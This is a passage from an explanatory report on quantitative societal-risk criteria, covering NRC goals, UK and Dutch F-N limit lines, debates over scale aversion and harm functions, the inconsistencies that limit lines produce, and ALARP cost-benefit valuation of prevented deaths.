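- For people within 10 miles, the average risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. This is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

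The NRC argued that these objectives would also protect society, because the people closest to a plant face the greatest danger. A plant safe enough for them would generally expose people further away to much less risk, so the total risk to society would be well below what the cancer objective alone would allow.

This argument is about expected deaths, and it does not limit how many people one accident can kill. Suppose a million people live within 10 miles of a plant. The cancer objective allows an average of two deaths a year among them. In principle, all of these deaths could come from one type of accident that kills 20,000 people once every 10,000 years on average. That is ten times as often as Britain's upper level allows for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The objective on early deaths might rule out such a plant, but neither objective becomes stricter as the nearby population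 grows.

In practice, the NRC's staff often use two simpler measures that don't require an estimate of how many people would die. They look for a frequency of core damage below 10⁻⁴ a year and a frequency of large early releases below 10⁻⁵ a year.

A newer method brings back a graph similar to Farmer's. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, developed it for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020. The applicant groups similar accident sequences and plots each group's frequency against the dose that a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. The target line passes through these points:

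| Dose at the site boundary (mSv) | Target frequency (per year) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻² |
| 250 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 7,500 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The line's slope is about 1.4 between the first two points and 1.6 between the last two, close to Farmer's 1.5. The applicant and the NRC use the line to help decide which accidents the design must withstand and which equipment needs the strictest standards, but not as a strict boundary between acceptable and unacceptable designs. Each group of accidents is a separate point on the graph, so the method also includes limits for the whole plant, among them the two health objectives of 1986. The graph shows the dose to one person, not the number of people exposed.

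### The limits at 100 deaths

HSE sets its criterion for major hazards at 50 deaths. The table's value for 100 deaths, 10⁻⁴ a year, is extrapolated from that point on the assumption that the limit follows a line of slope 1, given by 0.01/N.

| Limit | Highest frequency of 100 or more deaths (per year) | Average interval | Deaths that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| British major hazards | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | Mostly immediate |
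| UK nuclear, upper level | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | Immediate and eventual |
| UK nuclear, lower level | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years | Immediate and eventual |
| Dutch nuclear | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years | Within a few weeks |

Britain's upper level for a nuclear site is ten times stricter than its limit for a chemical site, and the gap is wider if deaths are weighted by years of life lost. With HSE's suggested weight of 0.43 for late deaths, 100 late cancer deaths count as about 43 ordinary deaths. The chemical limit of 0.01/N allows 43 deaths at 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which is 23 times the nuclear level. The Netherlands applies the same limit to reactors and chemical plants, and does not count a reactor's late cancers towards it.

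## Whether one large accident should count for more than many small ones

An analyst can use a harm function to express whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each, and by how much. The function gives an accident that kills N people a score of N^α. An accident with one death always scores 1, so a larger accident's score is the number of single-death accidents it is equivalent to.

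| Exponent α | Score of an accident that kills 100 people | Weight of each death in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 631 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |

An exponent of 2 on the number of deaths corresponds to the slope of the Dutch limit line, and 1.4 fits the weighted scores that HSE once used for chemical sites. A survey about road accidents produced an estimate of 0.84, though an exponent below 1 may seem perverse because it gives a death in a large accident less weight than a death in a small one.

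The same function applies to accidents that may never happen. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, hold expected deaths constant and ask whether society should prefer the option with the less variable death toll. One certain death and a 1% chance of 100 deaths both equal one expected death. If the number of deaths is squared, the certain death scores 1 and the 1% chance scores 0.01 × 10,000, or 100.

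### Reasons to give large accidents extra weight

Jonkman and colleagues observe that a vast number of small accidents can go almost unnoticed, while one with many deaths "can shock a nation". They cite psychological research that found dread, or a hazard's potential for catastrophe, helped explain how people perceived its risk.

A large accident can also destroy a community. If 100 residents of one village die together, the dead may include the relatives and neighbours who would have supported the bereaved. If 100 people die separately across a country, most bereaved families still have that support.

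But the number of deaths is a poor guide to this kind of harm. Rheinberger and Treich cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly when one of the four available aircraft has a fatal defect. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that all of them die, and otherwise nobody does. An exponent of 2 gives separate flights a score of 1 and the shared flight a score of 4, yet Schelling thought the family should fly together because that almost eliminates the chance that any of them will be bereaved. By contrast, the American president and vice president fly separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

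Emergency services may be unable to cope with a large accident. A hospital that can treat 20 burn victims at once may lose patients it would have saved if they had arrived on different days. These extra deaths are a good reason to estimate N carefully, but an analyst who includes them in N and also raises the exponent to account for them counts them twice.

Large accidents can also damage trust in institutions. In its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, HSE listed public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator among the effects that are hard to quantify. HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* gives nuclear power, railway travel and genetically modified organisms as typical examples of hazards that raise such concerns.

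An accident may also reveal that a technology is more dangerous than people thought. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that accidents act as signals of future trouble. A small accident at a new type of reactor could cast doubt on every reactor of that design, while a bus crash with more deaths might reveal nothing new. They conclude that there is too little justification for using any function of the number of deaths to model an accident's impact on society. If the score is meant to predict how society will respond, this counts against an exponent of 1 as well as an exponent of 2.

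The dioxin release at Seveso, for example, caused no known deaths, so it scores zero with any of these exponents. Yet the European Union's rules on major industrial accidents are named after it.

### Reasons to count every death equally

Someone who dies in an accident loses as much whether they die alone or with 99 others. But with an exponent above 1, the value of saving one person depends on how many other people die. If the exponent is 2, reducing an accident's death toll from 100 to 99 lowers its score by 199, while saving a person who would have died alone lowers the score by 1. Rheinberger and Treich note that many scholars object to this property because a policy's value can then depend on people the policy does not affect.

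Giving large accidents extra weight can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two measures. The first would prevent an accident that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years on average, and the second would prevent nine deaths a year in separate accidents. With an exponent of 2 on the number of deaths, the first measure is worth 10,000/1,000, or 10 a year, and the second is worth 9. The regulator would choose the first and save an average of 0.1 lives a year instead of nine. With an exponent of 1.4, the regulator would choose the second measure, but would still prefer the first to a measure that prevented 0.6 deaths a year in separate accidents.

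A supporter of scale aversion could reply that the extra weight represents harm to the survivors and to society, and that preventing this harm can be worth some additional deaths. That position is coherent, but the harm has to be large enough to justify the weight. With an exponent of 2, the wider harm from an accident that kills 100 people must be as bad as another 9,900 deaths. With an exponent of 1.4, the figure is 531.

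Scale aversion can conflict with fairness too. Rheinberger and Treich compare three situations in which two people are at risk and the expected number of deaths is one:

- a coin toss decides whether both live or both die;
- a coin toss decides which of them dies;
- one particular person is certain to die.

With an exponent of 2, a 50% chance that both people die together scores 2, while the certain death of one particular person and a fair coin toss over who dies each score 1. By this measure, condemning one particular person is less harmful than giving both an equal chance of surviving together, and exactly as harmful as the coin toss.

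People disagree about such cases. Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let each of the 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. Both options have one expected death, but several people might die under the second. Of the 118 respondents, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

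### What people choose in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies of choices about human lives, published between 1981 and 2012. In 13 of them, people tended to prefer the risk of a large accident to more frequent small losses or a certain loss. Three results showed scale aversion and three were mixed.

Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Fischhoff (1983) offered choices between certain and uncertain losses of 100 to 100,000 lives, and at least 70% of people chose the uncertain loss every time. Rheinberger (2010) had people choose between road safety policies that differed in the number and severity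 of accidents. Their choices implied an exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths, which means that an accident with 10 deaths counts as about seven single deaths.

Among the exceptions, Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong scale aversion in 22 senior French administrators, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about the demands of their jobs. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found scale aversion in a survey about electricity generation, where respondents focused on how many people a nuclear accident would kill and paid little attention to its probability. Because people dread nuclear accidents and are used to road accidents, the type of hazard may explain this result better than the number of deaths.

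The wording of the question can also reverse the result. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% did when it described the same outcomes as deaths. When Druckman (2001) mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option. A regulator probably could not derive a reliable exponent from answers that depend so much on wording.

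One explanation for an exponent below 1 is that people cannot feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues (1997) found that respondents became less sensitive to the number of lives saved as the number at risk grew, an effect they called "psychophysical numbing". If numbing explains the survey results, they are weak evidence that deaths in large accidents matter less. Correcting for it would bring the exponent back towards 1, but would not by itself justify an exponent above 1.

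### Surveys of British rail passengers

The British transport surveys matter more for policy because their results influenced how much railways spent on safety. After a fire at King's Cross Underground station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how passengers valued safety. About half of all Underground deaths could be expected in accidents that killed ten or more people, so giving these accidents extra weight would have greatly changed London Underground's budget.

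*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the main survey, which took place in early 1994. It involved 30 focus groups, and 222 people answered the questions about the scale of accidents. Of these, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate ones, while 67% disagreed. Respondents then compared two schemes that cost the same and would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. The scheme that prevented small accidents was preferred by 46% and the one that prevented large accidents by 23%, while 31% considered them equally good.

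Respondents who preferred one scheme over the other also said how many small accidents the small-accident scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. On average, they valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing a death in a small one. Some respondents doubted that spending money could prevent large accidents, because the causes were so unpredictable. Their answers may therefore reflect this doubt as well as the value they placed on preventing the deaths, although they were told to assume that both schemes would work.

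Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, concluded that people valued safety on the Underground more highly than on the roads. They attributed the difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of large accidents.

In 1994 British Rail decided to value preventing a death at £2 million where large numbers of people were at risk with little control, and at £715,330 in cases such as single-death accidents on platforms. The higher value was 2.8 times the lower one. For an accident that kills 30 people, this is equivalent to an exponent of about 1.3. But British Rail based this multiplier on expert judgement, and the multiplier also covered dread, blame, lack of control and other factors besides the number of deaths.

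Later surveys gave little support for such a difference. In 1998, 20% of 130 people surveyed thought the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. The next year, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy press coverage. Researchers then surveyed 150 people around London, many of them regular rail users, and 23% held that view.

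In 2003 the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, abandoned the higher value for large accidents. Two larger surveys followed in 2006, one of 1,033 people face to face and the other of 1,957 people online. Respondents valued preventing a death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing the death of a responsible adult passenger who was the only person killed in a train accident. For a large tunnel fire, the ratio was 1.11. The premium for large accidents was not statistically significant. Even if "large" meant only ten deaths, a ratio of 1.18 would correspond to an exponent of 1.07.

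Philip Thomas, an engineering professor at City University London, disputes how the researchers averaged the answers. In *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents*, he argues that their method is biased towards low values and led the railways to stop spending three times as much to prevent a death in a major accident.

Under this method, the option a person values more gets a score of 1 and the other gets a fraction. The researchers average each option's scores and then divide one average by the other. They adopted this method because averaging people's ratios directly can give contradictory results. If half of a group values deaths in large accidents twice as highly as deaths in small ones and the other half does the reverse, the average ratio of large to small is 1.25, but so is the average ratio of small to large. The new method gives a ratio of 1 in both directions.

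Thomas has a point, because the method gives little weight to strong views. Suppose that 10% of people think a death in a large accident is 100 times as bad as one in a small accident, and everyone else thinks the two are equal. The ordinary average is 10.9, and the new method gives 1.11. But neither method supports scale aversion in the Underground survey, where the ordinary average is 0.98 and the new method lowers it to 0.79. Twice as many respondents also preferred the scheme for small accidents as the one for large accidents, and that comparison involves no averaging.

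### How people react after an accident

People's stated preferences can differ from how they, the media and governments react after a disaster. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept more harm from many small accidents than from rarer, more severe ones. Nuclear engineers of that decade had inferred this from society's apparent tolerance of everyday hazards. But that tolerance may have causes other than the size of the accidents. People choose to drive and feel in control of their cars, whereas they have no control over a nearby reactor.

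More recent experiments do show a stronger reaction to large events. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) analysed seven experiments in which a total of 841 participants experienced disasters in a simulated world. A single large disaster made people more likely to move away from the affected region than repeated small ones did, although the overall risk was the same. The participants were responding to events that affected them, whereas the transport surveys asked people how to protect others. A person can therefore move away from a region after a disaster and still think that public money should save as many lives as possible.

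HSE's move away from scale aversion followed a similar distinction. Its guidance to inspectors does not identify the research that prompted the change, but O'Donnell summarises two reviews done for HSE at about that time. The first, a 2008 internal memo by A. Rushton, found little evidence that society is averse to accidents simply because they kill many people. Society reacts more strongly to accidents that people dread, that suggest future dangers, or for which they can blame a company or the government. The second, a 2009 report by the consultancy ERM, found some support for considering scale aversion when making a decision, but on balance advised against including it in the numerical estimate of risk.

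### Counting the wider damage directly

A regulator can account for wider damage to society without raising the exponent. *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (Keeney, 1980) proposed one model for the direct, personal impact of deaths and another for their indirect impact on society. The analyst then combines the two models.

Suppose a ferry sinking and a chemical plant explosion each kill 100 people, and the explosion also forces 20,000 people to leave their homes for months. The harm function gives both accidents the same score, whatever its exponent. If the regulator judged the evacuation to be as bad as 50 deaths, counting the damage directly would give the ferry a score of 100 and the plant 150. A measure that shortened the evacuation would then receive credit even if it saved no lives.

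One objection is that somebody has to decide how many deaths an evacuation is equivalent to, and lost trust is even harder to measure. A higher exponent is simpler, but it still assigns the damage a value. An exponent of 2 would count the wider damage from the ferry and from the plant as another 9,900 deaths each, regardless of what happened to the survivors. A regulator that considers this damage too uncertain to quantify can follow ERM's advice, keep the exponent at 1, and discuss the damage separately when it makes the decision.

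People may object to the cause of an accident as well as the damage. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues that quantified risk assessment pays too little attention to the cause of a hazard. If a company kills 100 people by ignoring a known fault, the public may reasonably demand more of it than of a company whose plant kills 100 people after an unforeseeable earthquake. An exponent applied to the number of deaths cannot distinguish between these cases, because the number is the same.

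## Where limit lines give inconsistent verdicts

A plant fails a limit line if its F-N curve is above the line at any number of deaths, whereas a harm function gives the plant a single score. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that the limit-line test is inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

### One ratio decides the result

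Evans and Høj restate the argument in terms of v, the largest ratio of the plant's F(N) to the limit at any N. The plant passes if v is at most 1. A regulator who used the line to choose between several designs would pick the one with the lowest v. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule because it minimises a maximum. Only the point on the curve where the ratio is largest affects the result.

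The invented plant exceeds the Dutch line about ninefold at both 30 and 300 deaths, so eliminating any one of its three accidents would leave v at about 9. Yet eliminating either the 3-death or the 30-death accident would prevent almost half of the plant's expected deaths.

### A safer plant can fail while a more dangerous one passes

In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj compares two systems that both just meet the limit 0.01/N. The first has a single possible accident. The second follows the line up to 1,000 deaths and has 7.5 times as many expected deaths as the first.

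In the table, system A has one possible accident, which kills 100 people, and system B follows the line up to 1,000 deaths. If A's accident becomes slightly more frequent, A fails while B still passes, even though B is more dangerous.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of 100 or more deaths (per year) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Largest ratio to the limit (v) | 1.2 | 1 |
| Result under 0.01/N | Fails | Passes |
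| Expected deaths per year | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Yearly harm if an accident counts as N² | 1.2 | About 20 |

B has a fatal accident about once every 100 years, and A has one about once every 8,300 years. B's accidents with 100 or more deaths are almost as frequent as A's, and some of B's kill 1,000 people.

Scale aversion does not justify the verdict, because squaring the number of deaths makes B look even worse relative to A. Someone who cared only whether an accident killed at least 100 people would consider A worse, but that person would have to ignore an accident with 99 deaths and consider 1,000 deaths no worse than 100.

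Jongejan shows why a fixed line cannot match a harm function. Suppose a regulator judges a plant just acceptable with a frequency of 10⁻² a year for a 10-death accident and 10⁻⁴ a year for a 100-death accident. The regulator draws a limit that follows the plant's curve exactly, so the limit for 10 or more deaths is 0.0101 a year.

Now suppose the operator eliminates the larger accident. If the regulator weights each accident by the square of its deaths, each contributed 1 to the original harm of 2. The regulator should now accept the 10-death accident at 0.02 a year, but the limit is still 0.0101. That limit would remain correct only if the regulator thought an accident with 100 deaths was no worse than one with 10. The right limit at 10 deaths depends on what else can happen at the plant, which a line fixed in advance cannot take into account.

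Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected harm instead, which is the sum of each accident's harm multiplied by its frequency. Someone still has to choose the harm function, but choosing the slope of a limit line involves a similar judgement. Expected harm is lower for A than for B whether the regulator measures harm by the number of deaths or by the square of that number.

### Splitting and merging sites

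Suppose A's accident could start in either of two identical storage tanks, with a frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year for each tank. If two companies own the tanks and the regulator assesses them separately, each tank is at 60% of the limit for 100 deaths and passes. If one company owns both, the site is at 120% of the limit and fails, even though the tanks and the people living near them are the same.

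The result therefore depends on what the regulator counts as one activity, a question that would also arise if each AI developer had its own limit. HSE's 50-death criterion covers everything one company controls on a site. If HSE applied the line 0.01/N in the same way, a company whose site failed could sell one tank to a neighbouring company, and both companies' sites could then pass.

Jongejan, citing *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk* (Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling, 1996), warns that a large plant could meet a limit line by dividing itself into smaller legal entities. Dutch rules originally guarded against this by treating the new companies as neighbours. The individual risk between them would almost certainly have been too high, forcing one to close. The government dropped this provision when it introduced the 2004 decree on external safety.

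Pipelines have no obvious unit for applying a limit line. HSE's 2001 criterion treats a whole pipeline as one activity. According to minutes from the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA (2007), HSE later accepted applying its lines to each kilometre, after equating a kilometre of pipeline with the perimeter of a medium-sized chemical site. The gas industry's line covered 1.6 kilometres, because its code required operators to recheck the population along sections of that length every four years. For a 100-kilometre pipeline, a limit per kilometre allows 100 times as many accidents as the same limit for the whole pipeline.

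A limit per kilometre can also favour the more dangerous of two routes, as Jongejan shows with two roads of 25 kilometres. Every kilometre of the first just meets the Dutch transport limit. One kilometre of the second exceeds the limit fivefold, and the risk on the other 24 is low. Only the first road passes, although its total risk is higher. The limit for accidents with 10 or more deaths is 10⁻⁴ a year per kilometre, so the total frequency of such accidents is 2.5 × 10⁻³ a year on the first road and little more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the second. A regulator might still object to the second road because its risk is concentrated on one community, which is a reason to protect that community but does not make the first road safer overall.

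### Limits that grow with the activity

One remedy is to make the limit proportional to the size of the activity. Jongejan illustrates this with an invented network of six roads and a national limit of 1.5/N² for dangerous goods. He divides the limit among the roads according to how much each carries, weighted by how hazardous each substance is. The busiest road has 36% of the weighted traffic, so its limit is 0.54/N². Jongejan admits that the method lacks scientific rigour, since the shares should ideally depend on what it costs to reduce the risk on each road.

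With a proportional limit, splitting a site into identical halves does not make the limit easier to meet. If each of A's tanks had half the limit, or 0.005/N, its allowed frequency for 100 deaths would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Both tanks would fail, as they do when counted together.

The proportional limit does not help when the systems differ. Evans and Verlander require that two systems that are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable together, judged against the sum of their limits. Evans and Høj give a counterexample with a limit of 1/N for each system. One system has accidents that kill 10 people, at a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other has accidents that kill 100, at a frequency of 0.01 a year.

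Jongejan mentions that Evans and Verlander made the point with an example of two airlines, in which moving activities from one to the other could change whether the risks were acceptable. The same numbers can describe a case where one airline flies only small aircraft and the other only large ones, and they then either exchange half their fleets or merge.

| Arrangement | F(10) (per year) | Limit at 10 deaths | F(100) (per year) | Limit at 100 deaths | v |
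|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline with small aircraft | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Airline with large aircraft | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Each airline after the exchange | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Merged airline | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

The same aircraft crash equally often in every arrangement, and the expected total is always two deaths a year. But after the exchange or the merger, the airlines are at only 55% of their limit, because each original airline used up its limit at one size of accident and left most of it unused at the other. If every crash became 50% more frequent, the two original airlines would both fail, with v at 1.5, while the merged airline would pass, with v at about 0.83. A company that combines different kinds of hazard therefore gets an advantage unrelated to safety.

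Expected harm does not have this problem if the limits are added, because expected harms also add. Two systems that are each exactly at their limit are together exactly at the combined limit. But a *fixed* cap on expected harm for each site can still reward splitting. With a cap of 0.01 expected deaths a year, A's two tanks would pass separately with 0.006 each and fail together with 0.012. Replacing the line with a limit on total expected harm removes the inconsistency between kinds of accident, but the regulator still has to decide what share of the total each site gets.

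### Averaging uncertain curves

The same arithmetic causes trouble when analysts disagree about a single plant. Suppose a regulator considers two models equally likely to be right. In the first, the plant's only possible accident kills 10 people and has a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻³ a year. In the second, it kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Under either model, the accident's frequency exceeds the limit of 0.01/N a year by 50%.

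If the regulator averages the two curves, F(10) is 8.25 × 10⁻⁴ and F(100) is 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. These are 83% and 75% of the limit, so the plant passes, even though the regulator knows it would fail whichever model is right. Expected deaths are 0.015 a year under each model and under the average, so a cap on expected deaths would give the same verdict in all three cases.

An average also hides how uncertain the frequency is. Suppose one model estimates the frequency of a 100-death accident at a plant as 10⁻⁶ a year, and another estimates it as 10⁻³. The average is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, the same as for a plant where all models agree on that frequency. Expected harm is also the same for both plants.

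Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, criticises the usual harm functions for this insensitivity. He shows that these functions are risk neutral and "disaster averse", his term for scale aversion, although authors since the 1970s had described their single parameter as the degree of "risk aversion". Jongejan explains the difference using Bedford's work from 2005. For rare accidents, the expected harm is close to a sum like HSE's risk integral. The exponent in that sum reflects how much worse a large accident is than a small one, not how much the regulator dislikes uncertainty about how often accidents will happen.

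Bedford proposes a family of functions with a second parameter for dislike of uncertainty about accident frequency. A regulator could then prefer a plant with a well-known frequency to one with the same average frequency but more uncertainty. However, the regulator would have to choose and defend two parameters instead of one.

### Lines as screens

HSE acknowledged in 2001 that F-N curves had drawbacks but said it had found them helpful "in the absence of much else" if used sensibly. Jongejan also considers limit lines a practical way to roughly balance risks against other interests, although he doubts that anyone can easily derive them from expected harm.

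The objections matter less if a line only determines which sites deserve closer scrutiny. If A fails such a screen, it only has to undergo a more detailed study. Although B passes, its curve is 100 times higher than the lower British line of 10⁻⁴/N, so its operator would still have to show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable.

In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE converted its line into a limit on expected deaths. A has 12,000 expected deaths per million years, well below the upper boundary of 75,000, while B is almost exactly at that boundary. Inspectors following the guidance would have expected a more thorough analysis from B, even though B passes the line and A fails it. HSE told inspectors to treat the values as an indication of the level of risk because the inputs could be very uncertain.

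The pipeline operators also agreed on a limited role for their lines. UKOPA said that the lines in the pipeline codes were an industry standard, and that comparing a pipeline's risk with them did not show that the operator had met HSE's ALARP requirements. At the same meeting, HSE said that its only formally declared policy on F-N curves was the 50-death criterion. A meets that criterion, since its frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year is below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and fails only if the criterion is extended from a single point into a line.

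A published line also has practical advantages over a full harm calculation. Operators know in advance how often accidents of each size are allowed to happen, and nobody has to debate the harm function again for every site. With a steep harm function, the total harm can depend heavily on the rarest accidents, which analysts know least about. Half of B's score of 20 comes from accidents that kill exactly 1,000 people. If those accidents killed 2,000 instead, the score would rise to 50.

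A limit line also restricts the frequency of disasters directly. A cap of 0.05 expected deaths a year would allow an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 20,000 years, whereas the line 0.01/N allows it only once in 100,000 years. A regulator who wants a firm limit on very large accidents may accept some inconsistent verdicts in other cases.

This defence does not cover using lines to compare safety measures or designs, because v can stay the same even when a measure saves many lives. It is also weaker where a developer who passes the test can skip further work. For example, Rotterdam's rule requires planners to compare designs with a lower societal risk only if the development is above the line.

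Averaging remains a problem even when the limit line is used as a screen, but the regulator can avoid it by testing each model's curve before combining the curves. Splitting a site is harder to deal with, because small enough units may never trigger the closer scrutiny that is supposed to catch the line's errors. To prevent this, the regulator needs a rule about which units to count together, or a limit that shrinks when the site is divided.

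## What a limit line decides without putting a price on a death

In the previous section, system A failed the limit 0.01/N because its only accident, which kills 100 people, has a frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, above the limit of 10⁻⁴ for 100 deaths. A regulator can reach this verdict without knowing what safety measures cost or what a life is worth. System B passed, but its operator must still decide which further safety measures to buy. The F-N line doesn't help with that decision, which requires some exchange rate between money and safety.

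### A limit and a spending rule

In its 2001 document, HSE distinguishes rules based on equity from rules based on utility. An equity rule starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and usually sets a maximum risk. A utility rule compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit, usually in money. HSE's framework uses equity rules above the upper limit and mainly utility rules below it, with good practice as a minimum throughout.

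HSE objects to using a utility rule alone because it sets no upper bound on risk. Suppose a plant has an accident that kills 100 people once a century on average, and the only way to prevent it costs £100 million a year. The plant causes one expected death a year, so the measure costs £100 million per death prevented. By British standards that is too expensive, so under a utility rule alone the plant could carry on as it was. HSE also warns that an equity rule alone can make people pay a great deal for a small benefit, because regulators often end up applying it to unrealistic worst cases.

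ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* separates the limit on risk from the rule for spending on safety. An operator cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. If ONR judges the risk from an ageing plant to be intolerable, it expects the operator to shut the plant down unless there is no safer alternative. ONR also accepts that a risk can be unacceptable even after the operator has taken every reasonably practicable measure. The limit is then the only reason to close the plant, because the spending rule requires no further measures.

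At chemical sites, HSE required action almost regardless of cost only when the risk to an individual was intolerable. Its F-N criterion was therefore never as firm a limit as its criteria for individual risk.

### The value of a prevented death

Below the limit, the ALARP duty applies. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its test of gross disproportion from the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. To apply that test numerically, an analyst needs a money value for preventing a death.

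In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at £1 million, which meant that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10 for that reduction, they would pay £1 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. HSE stresses that the figure is a value for small reductions in risk, not the value of a particular person's life or the compensation a court would award for a death.

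HSE's guidance for chemical sites gave a figure of £1.65 million for 2008. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial, such as lost output and legal costs.

No official formula defines when a cost becomes *grossly* disproportionate. HSE's former director general, John Locke, suggested rules of thumb at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The cost could be up to three times the benefit for risks to workers. For the public, the factor was about two for low risks and about ten for high ones. With a factor of ten and HSE's current value, an operator would have to spend up to about £22.6 million per death prevented. HSE does not let operators rely on such a calculation alone or use it to undermine established good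 practice.

UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) works through two invented pipelines, using a factor of ten and a value of £2.5 million, which is HSE's 2001 figure adjusted for inflation. Both pipelines are above the industry's F-N line, which shows where an operator should consider further measures, not where the risk becomes intolerable. All four measures in the table would bring the pipeline below the line.

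| Pipeline and measure | Cost per year | Expected deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented | Multiple of £2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban, more frequent patrols | £2,700 | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ | £10.2 million | 4.1 |
| Suburban, protective slabs | £3,125 | 3.64 × 10⁻⁴ | £8.6 million | 3.4 |
| Rural, protective slabs | £9,375 | 3.70 × 10⁻⁴ | £25.4 million | 10.1 |
| Rural, thicker pipe | £25,000 | 4.01 × 10⁻⁴ | £62.3 million | 24.9 |

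UKOPA concludes that the suburban operator has not yet done enough and that the rural operator need not replace its pipe. Laying slabs at the rural site is a borderline case. After checking the assumptions, the operator may decide not to lay them and leave the pipeline's risk above the line. If the line were a binding limit, the operator would have to lay the slabs or find another way to bring the risk below it.

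The borderline result also depends on whether the analyst discounts future costs and benefits. UKOPA divides the cost of the slabs evenly over 40 years. HSE recommends discounting costs by 3.5% a year and safety benefits by 1.5%, because people prefer to have benefits sooner and pay later. With this discounting, the rural slabs cost roughly £34 million per death prevented, more than 13 times UKOPA's value, and are no longer borderline.

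### The price a binding limit implies

Suppose system A's operator can spend £1 million a year to reduce the frequency of its accident, which kills 100 people, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴ a year. This reduction of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year prevents 0.002 expected deaths a year, or one death in 500 years, at a cost of £500 million per death prevented.

This price depends on what the measure costs at this plant, and nobody chose it when the regulator set the limit. If the same improvement cost £10,000 a year, the same limit would imply a price of £5 million.

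To an economist, spending £500 million per death prevented looks like a misallocation, since it is about 220 times HSE's value. If safety measures elsewhere cost £2,264,000 per death prevented, the same £1 million a year would prevent about 0.44 deaths a year instead of 0.002. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues more generally that consistent values would increase efforts to reduce risk in some areas and curb them in others, where the benefits do not justify the costs. Jongejan goes further and argues that letting risks increase would sometimes be reasonable.

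Defenders of limits can reply that limits are meant to serve other ends, such as fairness, rather than to save the most lives per pound. If system A's accident always threatens the same 100 people, each faces a risk of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which is above HSE's limit of 10⁻⁴ for members of the public. The £1 million brings their risk down to the limit, which on this view is the most that anyone should have to bear. Spending it elsewhere would save more lives but leave these people above the limit.

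Dutch policy rests on a similar idea. According to RIVM's *Coping rationally with risks*, the government meant its limit on individual risk to protect everyone equally, but this was not always feasible. At least 37,000 residents still faced risks above the limit from hazardous substances, 14,000 of them near LPG stations.

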